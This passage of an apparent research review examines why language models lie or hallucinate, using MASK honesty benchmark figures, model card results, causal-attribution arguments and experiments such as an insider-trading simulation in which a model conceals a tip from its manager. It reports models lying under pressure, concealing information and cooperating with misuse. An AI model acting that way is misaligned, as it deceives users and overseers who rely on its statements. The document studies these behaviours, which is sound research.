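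| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.7% | 48.4% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 71.2% |

These figures don't measure how often the models lied in ordinary use. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard, reports that the writers developed their prompts adversarially against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. The figures show that strong pressure could make every model they cover contradict itself often, and that some did so more than twice as often as others.

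A prompt can also make a model more honest. Ren and colleagues found that an instruction to respond honestly and truthfully improved honesty by 12.2 percent in Llama-2-7B and 8.8 percent in Llama-2-13B. They separately trained small additions to the weights that moved the models' activations towards those of a model told to be honest, which improved honesty by 6.6 and 13.1 percent respectively. On average across the two models, the instruction helped about as much as the training.

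Letting a model reason in writing before it answers also changes the context, because the reasoning becomes part of the text it continues. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score, the share of scenarios in which it didn't lie, rose from 72.3 to 82.1 percent when it reasoned first. But o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 49.7, 48.9 and 46.8 percent at low, medium and high reasoning effort, differences within the margin of error. More reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a conflict with its beliefs, but also to work out which answer the prompt is meant to elicit.

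### Drawing the answer more than once

The decoder can change the rate even if the prompt stays the same. Suppose that, under pressure, a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and a false one 0.4. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the decoder gives the false answer 40 percent of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 31 percent of the time. A decoder that always takes the most likely answer would never give the false one.

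If the false answer instead has a probability of 0.6, the same decoder gives it every time. Lowering the temperature therefore removes false answers that the model ranks second but makes those it ranks first more frequent.

MASK ran each scenario ten times, which helps separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in 42.1 percent of scenarios. If it had the same 26.6 percent chance of lying in every scenario, that figure would have been about 95 percent. It never lied in more than half of the scenarios, and in the others it lied in roughly 63 percent of runs on average. Its lies were concentrated in certain scenarios, so the prompt mattered more than chance. But the values in the last column of the table are much higher than those in the column before it, so a single run misses many scenarios in which the model sometimes lies.

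### Larger models know more but are no more honest

Ren and colleagues also compared the amount of computation used to train 27 models with the models' accuracy and honesty. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Training computation had a correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty.

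They conclude that higher honesty scores probably reflect design decisions and fine-tuning, not just capabilities gained in pretraining. If knowledge made models honest, honesty would have risen with accuracy. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI likewise reports that training the model to be honest reduces lying. However, the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because larger models also differ from smaller ones in data and design.

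The negative correlation is also weaker than it looks, since a model without a belief can't lie about it. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, lied in 13.1 percent of scenarios, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it stated its belief in only 13.9 percent and did neither in the other 73 percent. In the scenarios where a model either stated or contradicted its belief, Llama lied 49 percent of the time and Claude 36 percent.

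When Ren and colleagues excluded scenarios where a model had no belief, the negative correlation between honesty and computation weakened. When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs, the correlation disappeared. In a post about the benchmark, they write that they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it falls.

### Scores for newer models

Many later models do much better than those in the table. Honesty scores on the leaderboard range from about 42 to 96 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3 percent. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar figure for a later model, apparently also on MASK.

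Progress has been uneven. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent in 2025. xAI had already stated in the model card that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. On a modified version of MASK, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 43 percent for Grok 4 and 27 percent for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6.

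Most of that last drop could come from a change in scoring. The newer test, MASK-Rectified, doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and aware of it. Since xAI reports different models under the old and new rules, we can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Scoring one model's responses under both rules would show how much the change in scoring lowers the rate.

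Hallucination rates depend just as heavily on the test. On xAI's own test of information-seeking questions, the share of unsupported or fabricated claims was 0.98 percent for Grok 4.5, 1.1 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.7 percent for Grok 4.6 and 3.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered between 28 and 47 percent of questions wrongly. The two sets of figures can't measure progress because SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard, though the newer models may well be better too.

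### Lying or playing a role?

xAI's change in scoring reflects a common objection to MASK. If a system prompt makes the model a company's spokesperson, and it then denies a fault in the product, perhaps it is only following instructions or acting a part.

Scale Labs says that 15 to 25 percent of the pressure prompts ask for the falsehood directly in most kinds of scenario, and about half do in disinformation scenarios. Weighted by the number of scenarios of each kind, direct requests should make up between 19 and 28 percent of all prompts. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of scenarios, so assuming the same mix of prompts, it must have told a lie that nobody directly asked for in at least 35 percent of scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in only 26.6 percent, so direct requests could in principle account for all of its lies.

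Ren and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o would admit to lying. After each response to a pressure prompt, they sent a follow-up that took the model out of its role and asked about its answer. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6 percent of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. This is good evidence that the model treated its earlier statements as false. It doesn't rule out role-play, since an actor would also admit after a performance that a line was untrue.

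The objection conflates the reason for a statement with its effect on the hearer. Obedience may well explain why the model denies the fault, but the customer is still meant to believe the denial, so it is a lie in the operational sense. A user who asks for a piece of disinformation knows it is false, so it deceives someone only if the user passes it on. A rule that excludes all role-play would excuse the spokesperson as well as the playwright, so any such rule has to depend on what the audience knows.

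MASK also misses some lies because it checks each response against a single proposition, and a model may state that proposition correctly but lie about something else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that when a language model read the full transcripts, it often found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this is less of a problem for comparing models, since large differences between them should still show.

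### Do models keep their order?

If a model's internal make-up includes a general level of honesty, a harder test should raise every model's rate of falsehoods but leave their ranking roughly the same. If the ranking changes, the effect of the context depends on the model, as it did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

Some results favour a general disposition. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest outcomes more also lied less often on MASK (correlation −0.52). The choices involved no pressure to lie, so something carried over between the settings. Grok 4.5 also did better than Grok 4.6 on all three of xAI's tests of honesty, sycophancy and hallucination, but with only two models, all three tests would favour the same one by chance a quarter of the time.

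The evidence from games is weaker. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game and finds no significant relationship. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant. Winning also takes skill, so an honest but capable model could do well once the rules require it to deceive.

In other comparisons, the order changes. Kalai and colleagues gave one point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each error, both with and without the rule included in the question.

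| Model | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Gemini led in both conditions, but the order of the other three reversed. Their scores were close when the rule wasn't stated, and Grok 4's rose the most when it was. These scores reflect both accuracy and avoiding errors, so they don't measure guessing alone.

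Anthropic's tests of its own models show a similar pattern. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on questions with a false premise, the best of the earlier models. But when a request required a tool that the model didn't have, Opus 4.6 avoided making up a result only 26.0 percent of the time, versus 35.1 percent for the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview beat both, scoring 80 percent on false premises and 84.8 percent on missing tools. In both sets of results, the best model stayed first while some lower-ranked models changed places.

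A new model can also improve in most settings and get worse in one. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates and flatters much less than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. The Grok 4.20 card has a clearer example, in which xAI measured how often its models cooperated with misuse when acting as agents, first normally and then with a system prompt that encouraged it.

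| Model | Misuse rate, normal | Misuse rate, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 32% |

Grok 4.1 was the worst of the three without the system prompt, and Grok 4.20 was the worst with it. The test measures cooperation with misuse, which needn't involve false statements, but it shows that the same instruction can have opposite effects on two versions of a model.

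xAI attributes Grok 4.20's result to its closer following of system prompts. It suggests the same cause for the model's improvement on MASK. That is puzzling, because a model that followed MASK's pressure prompts more closely should lie more. If xAI is nevertheless right, a single disposition made the model more honest in one setting and easier to misuse in another, and neither score alone would predict the other.

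## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

xAI explained Grok 4.20's results after seeing them, by suggesting that the model follows system prompts more closely. An explanation of this kind can fit almost any result. To test the three accounts of why models assert falsehoods, we have to work out in advance what each one predicts when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. The table does this for a strong version of each account, in which its own factor is the main cause.

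| What researchers change | Training objective | Internal make-up | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward, with the same starting weights and questions | Errors rise or fall with how well guessing pays | The change depends on what the model could already do before training | The change appears mainly under prompts like those used in training |
| The data, with the same loss | Little change if guessing pays as before | Large changes if the new data teach a different disposition | The change appears mainly under prompts that resemble the new data |
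| An internal feature, by steering | No prediction | Errors change on many subjects and under many prompts | Some prompts cancel the effect |
| The prompt | Models still guess where training rewarded guessing | Error rates change, but models keep their order | Error rates change a lot, and the order can reverse |
| The subject | Errors depend on how training rewarded answers on that subject | A model that errs often on one subject errs often on others | Errors depend on cues in the question |

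No explanation fits every row. TruthRL changed only the reward for abstaining and cut errors by two thirds, but inoculation prompting changed the disposition a model learned without changing the loss. Tripling the activity of H-neurons had little effect on factual errors, but steering familiarity features did affect them. MASK's pressure prompts made every model contradict itself, though some did so more than twice as often as others.

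Even when an experiment changes only the reward, the comparison must account for abstention, because a model that abstains more will usually make fewer errors. A developer could get that reduction without any training by withholding every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares training with thresholding at equal rates of answering. In its preliminary experiments, a model trained with TruthRL had a lower error rate than its starting model with a threshold. The training had therefore not just made the model more cautious, but improved either its answers or its choice of which questions to answer.

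### Two causes at once

Changing one factor at a time can show that it matters, but researchers have to change two together to see how they combine. The error rates in this example are invented.

| Invented error rates | Told to always answer | Told to abstain if unsure | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to guess | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Model trained to abstain | 40% | 12% | 28 points |
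| Effect of training | 20 points | 38 points | |

On average, training to abstain lowers the error rate by (20 + 38)/2 = 29 points, and the prompt inviting the model to abstain lowers it by (10 + 28)/2 = 19 points. But the prompt lowers it by only 10 points in the model not trained to abstain and by 28 in the trained one, because the trained model has learned to use the invitation.

How much of the total fall, from 60 to 12 percent, is due to training depends on which change we make first. Training accounts for 20 of the 48 points (42 percent) if we change it first, but 38 points (79 percent) if we change the prompt first. Both calculations are correct, and nothing about the models makes one order better than the other.

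The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) explained the problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an argument about genes and environment, by comparing two ways of building a wall. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to measure their shares by the volumes of mortar and brick. Asking what share of a false birthday is due to training and what share to the prompt makes the same mistake.

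Statisticians often try to avoid the problem with analysis of variance, which divides up the variation across a population instead of a single result. In the invented example, if all four combinations are equally common, training accounts for 66 percent of the variance in error rates, the prompt for 28 percent and their interaction for the other 6. If nine out of ten models in use were trained to abstain, training's share would fall to 30 percent and the prompt's would rise to 67, even though every error rate in the table would stay the same. Lewontin calls such an analysis local because it describes one population at one time.

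He also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If everyone in our example told their model to abstain when unsure, the variance would rise from 321 to 361, because the two models differ most under that prompt.

In his view, we need to know the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of causes. The four error rates are a small table of this kind. The one exception is when effects add up. If the model trained to abstain had an error rate of 30 percent under the second prompt, training would remove 20 points under either prompt, the prompt would remove 10 points for either model, and we could state each effect without mentioning the other factor.

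Researchers also have to be able to measure or change the factors. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects from measurable factors. The same problem affects the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, where "the model" covers every difference in size, data and rewards. The interaction between model and prompt is real, but we can't tell which of those differences produced it.

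### A real experiment with one cell missing

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to running the two-by-two experiment on real models. It compared base models with the assistants made from them on 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95 percent. The assistants received each question both in the usual chat format and as the same plain text the base models received.

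| Model | Base, plain text | Assistant, plain text | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.28% | 3.88% | 7.32% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.08% | 0.48% | 2.86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41% | 1.70% | 4.15% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the change in weights accounts for most of the increase. This is true of ratios. With plain text, post-training multiplied confident errors by 4.1 to 13.7, and the chat format then multiplied them by 1.9 to 5.9. In percentage points, however, the chat format added more than the change in weights did in two of the three models. For LLaMA-3-8B, the chat format added 2.4 points and the change in weights added 0.4.

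The study didn't test a base model with the chat format, so we can't tell whether the format would make any model more confident or only post-trained ones. Its measure also combines being wrong with being sure, so a model could score worse without stating more falsehoods. In the main comparison, post-training changed both confidence and accuracy, lowering the share of correct answers in all five pairs of models.

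### Four mistakes in attributing deception

Some causal questions have a definite answer. If a model says the capital of France is Lyon, either the network gave "Lyon" the highest score or the decoder picked it despite its lower score. Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, has built a taxonomy around such questions. His preprint lists four mistakes researchers can make when they infer deception from a false statement.

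| Mistake | What researchers observe | What they wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason | The choice or reason already existed at that earlier point |
| Selection misattribution | The model gives a false answer | It scored the false answer above the true one |
| Utility misattribution | It scored the false answer higher | It did so because misleading the hearer brings an advantage |
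| Emergence misattribution | It misleads when that brings an advantage | It developed the strategy or goal independently |

He tested each inference on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. To test deferred commitment, he showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and had it reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the network's state was too, and no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When he asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the model gave that option about 99.9 percent of its answer probability. The models could therefore keep a secret choice stated in the prompt, but telling them to choose secretly hadn't made them settle on an option.

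GPT-4o often admitted, when asked afterwards, that what it had said under MASK's pressure prompts was false. Because the follow-up question had put the network into a new state, the admission shows how the model judged its statement later and doesn't prove that it registered the falsehood while making it. Written reasoning is better evidence of an earlier choice because it remains in the text. When Shkolnikov let the decoder sample a choice and left it in the conversation, later answers followed that choice in about 99 percent of cases.

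To test for selection misattribution, he gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. For example, one log recorded seven warnings, and he asked whether it recorded more than five. He measured the models' scores for "Yes" and "No" before the decoder drew an answer. Many decoders discard unlikely tokens before drawing. After this step, a false answer was still possible in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one draw in five was false.

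Sampling is a less likely explanation for the confident errors in the study by Huang and colleagues. They drew ten more answers to each question that an assistant had got confidently wrong, and in 68.4 percent of cases it kept repeating the same false name. The cause of those repeated errors must be in the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

### Does the model lie because it helps?

A model that favours a false answer may simply be mistaken. Shkolnikov rebuilt a well-known insider-trading simulation to test whether the advantage of misleading someone plays a part. A trading system called Alpha buys shares after a secret tip about a merger, and its manager, Amy, later asks whether it had non-public information. The answer "no" is always false. In one version, naming the source forfeits the gains, so lying lets Alpha keep them. In other versions, what Alpha reports doesn't affect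 the gains, or leaving out the source forfeits them.

If the models lied for gain, they should favour "No" most when it protects the gains. But the comparison of useful with useless falsehoods was inconclusive. The models too often failed control questions about which report would cost money, and if a model hasn't understood what a lie would earn, its answers can't show whether it lies for that reason.

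Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased the preference for concealment by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen, even when concealment lost money. Shkolnikov notes that this doesn't fit the stated objective, but he treats the comparison as exploratory because it uses the conditions in which the control questions had failed.

He did find that the models were sensitive to what Amy knew. With the payoff neutral, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 points higher, and Qwen's 13 points higher, when Amy didn't know about the tip than when she did. A general bias towards false answers can't explain this difference, because the same answer was false in both cases.

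The size of the effect depended a lot on the wording, though. For questions such as "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?", the effect was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen. For questions such as "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?", where concealing means saying "Yes", it was 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen. The models may have responded to Amy's state of knowledge, or the sentence saying that she knew may have made "Yes" a more natural answer to the first kind of question. A follow-up experiment on how Amy's beliefs matter was inconclusive.

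For the last mistake, Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave Alpha a goal and a reason to conceal the tip with one that also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. An increase is to be expected when the prompt tells models to conceal, and he doesn't claim that they can't work out the tactic themselves. He didn't preregister this experiment, unlike the others described here.

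The taxonomy's standard for a strategy that belongs to the model may be impossible to meet, because it counts any strategy from the prompt or the training data as external. A model's weights come from training, and everything else comes from its context. To explain false statements, it matters more whether the disposition to make them is now in the weights and under which prompts it appears. The taxonomy is most useful for its first three distinctions, which researchers can test without deciding whether the goal was the model's own.

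### What steering can prove

Suppose that strengthening an internal feature makes a model invent birthdays. This proves that a certain state of the network can produce invented birthdays, but not that the network is in that state when an ordinary user asks for a birthday.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes steering, in which researchers add a feature by hand, from ablation, in which they switch it off. Steering can show that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour in some context, and ablation can show that it is necessary on the prompts tested. But steering may bypass the computation that would normally have produced the feature.

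*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to illustrate the limits of experiments that change a model's activations. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, those activations affect refusals on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that those activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

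In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested steering on Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. They gave the models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by some distracting text, and asked for one name's task. After 8,000 training steps, a model with 1.4 billion weights got 298 of 400 questions wrong. Steering it towards the correct task corrected 239 of these errors, while steering in a random direction corrected only 12. The network could therefore use such a signal long before it reliably produced the right answer by itself. The researchers say that a related steering test doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

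A successful intervention also does not identify a unique internal cause. If the rest of a network responds only to the sum of two activations, adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3) to them changes its output in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in real networks, infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on behaviour. A vector that makes a model fabricate facts therefore need not be the one that causes fabrication without the intervention.

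A better test compares steering with the model's own activations, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does for other tasks. For birthdays, researchers would record a feature's activity when the model invents a date and when it abstains. Then, in new cases where the model invents a date, they would lower the feature only to its normal level for abstentions. If the model now abstained, the feature would probably contribute to ordinary inventions too. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku ran a similar test on the case where the model wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, but it often required steering far beyond normal strengths.

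Even this test wouldn't show where the state came from. A system prompt and a set of fine-tuning examples can shift the same persona vector, so two networks could be in the same state for different reasons. Researchers have to intervene in the training to find the origin.

### Training runs that differ only in the objective

The most direct test of whether next-token prediction causes falsehoods would be to pretrain two networks on the same data from the same initial weights, with different objectives. The nearest existing comparison uses diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the gaps over many rounds instead of adding one token after another. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, a diffusion model whose training started from Qwen's weights. Dream's hallucination rate on short factual questions was 92.5 percent, compared with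 89.1 percent for Qwen. Dream also failed to reject 98.5 percent of questions about invented things, compared with 94.1 percent for Qwen.

Guo and Tan acknowledge that converting Qwen into Dream required further training, which may have changed what the model knew. The decoders also differ, which can have a large effect. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Dimple, a diffusion model that describes pictures, mentioned objects that weren't in the picture at a rate of 19.6 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Changing Dimple's decoder to generate text in the ordinary order, without changing its weights, lowered the rate to 16.2 percent and closed about two thirds of the gap.

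Comparing diffusion models with autoregressive ones is also a weak test of the statistical argument by Kalai and colleagues, because that argument doesn't depend on the order in which a model produces text. Both kinds of model learn to match a body of text, and neither training objective rewards abstaining when a fact is missing. A more informative test would use a training objective that penalises false statements directly.

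In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on finished base models. They trained one copy further on facts with next-token prediction, and another with an added objective that lowers the probability of the model's own most likely wrong answers. On questions about less well-known subjects, Qwen3-8B got 38.5 percent right with next-token prediction alone and 48.6 percent with the added objective. Llama3-8B got 13.4 and 50.2 percent, but next-token training had lowered its score from 23.7 percent, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The added objective also exposes the model to wrong answers that the other copy never saw, so the training data differ too. And accuracy doesn't distinguish false answers from abstentions.

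Changing only the data is easier. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed training from a published checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, replacing some passages in the original data sequence. Later training used the same settings for this model and its control. With the same method, researchers could add birthdays that appear exactly once, or remove a common misconception, and measure what effect remains after post-training. A full test would train models on every combination of two datasets and two objectives, repeating each from several random starts, because the Olmo 3 checkpoints showed how much a model can fluctuate within a single run.

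### Following a model through every stage

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, like Olmo 3, was released with weights from each major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, along with the training code and data mixtures.

Comparing training stages can show when a change occurred, but usually not whether the objective or the data caused it, because the two usually change together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example from Olmo 3. It measures how much a model's explanations of its own answers help to predict its behaviour. This measure generally rose during post-training, including after a first round of fine-tuning on examples, but it fell when the developers fine-tuned one branch on a second set. The name of a stage is therefore a poor guide to its effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run the same stage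 with different data, and the same data with different objectives, then measure falsehoods and internal signals at every checkpoint.

### Models with known beliefs

Another problem with tests of lying is that researchers rarely know for certain what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that training a model to lie is a partly circular remedy. To prove that the model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build such test cases only from lies that some method can detect.

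Researchers can instead implant a belief by fine-tuning a model on many documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model changed its beliefs after training on such documents, even though it rated many of them as highly synthetic.

This method normally requires a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on a fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

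Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates activations in the network's middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the trained model, these words appeared no more for false facts than for true ones. But the model often dropped the implanted beliefs when a user challenged them, and these results come from small models. Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes their behavioural measure harder to trust, because they had trained the model to do well on it.

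Implanting a false belief in a model would let researchers separate truth from belief. Suppose they make a model believe that Lyon is the capital of France, and a pressure prompt then makes it say "Paris". The statement is true but contradicts the model's belief. A probe should mark it as true if the probe tracks truth, and as false if it tracks the model's belief.

Researchers could then train copies of this model with different rewards, one for pleasing the user and one for reporting its beliefs accurately, and test each copy with and without pressure. If the copies contradicted their beliefs at different rates under the same prompts, the reward would be a cause. If the difference appeared only under pressure, the reward and the prompt would interact, as in the invented table. If all copies still held the belief but only some stated it, the training would have changed how the network turns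 beliefs into statements.
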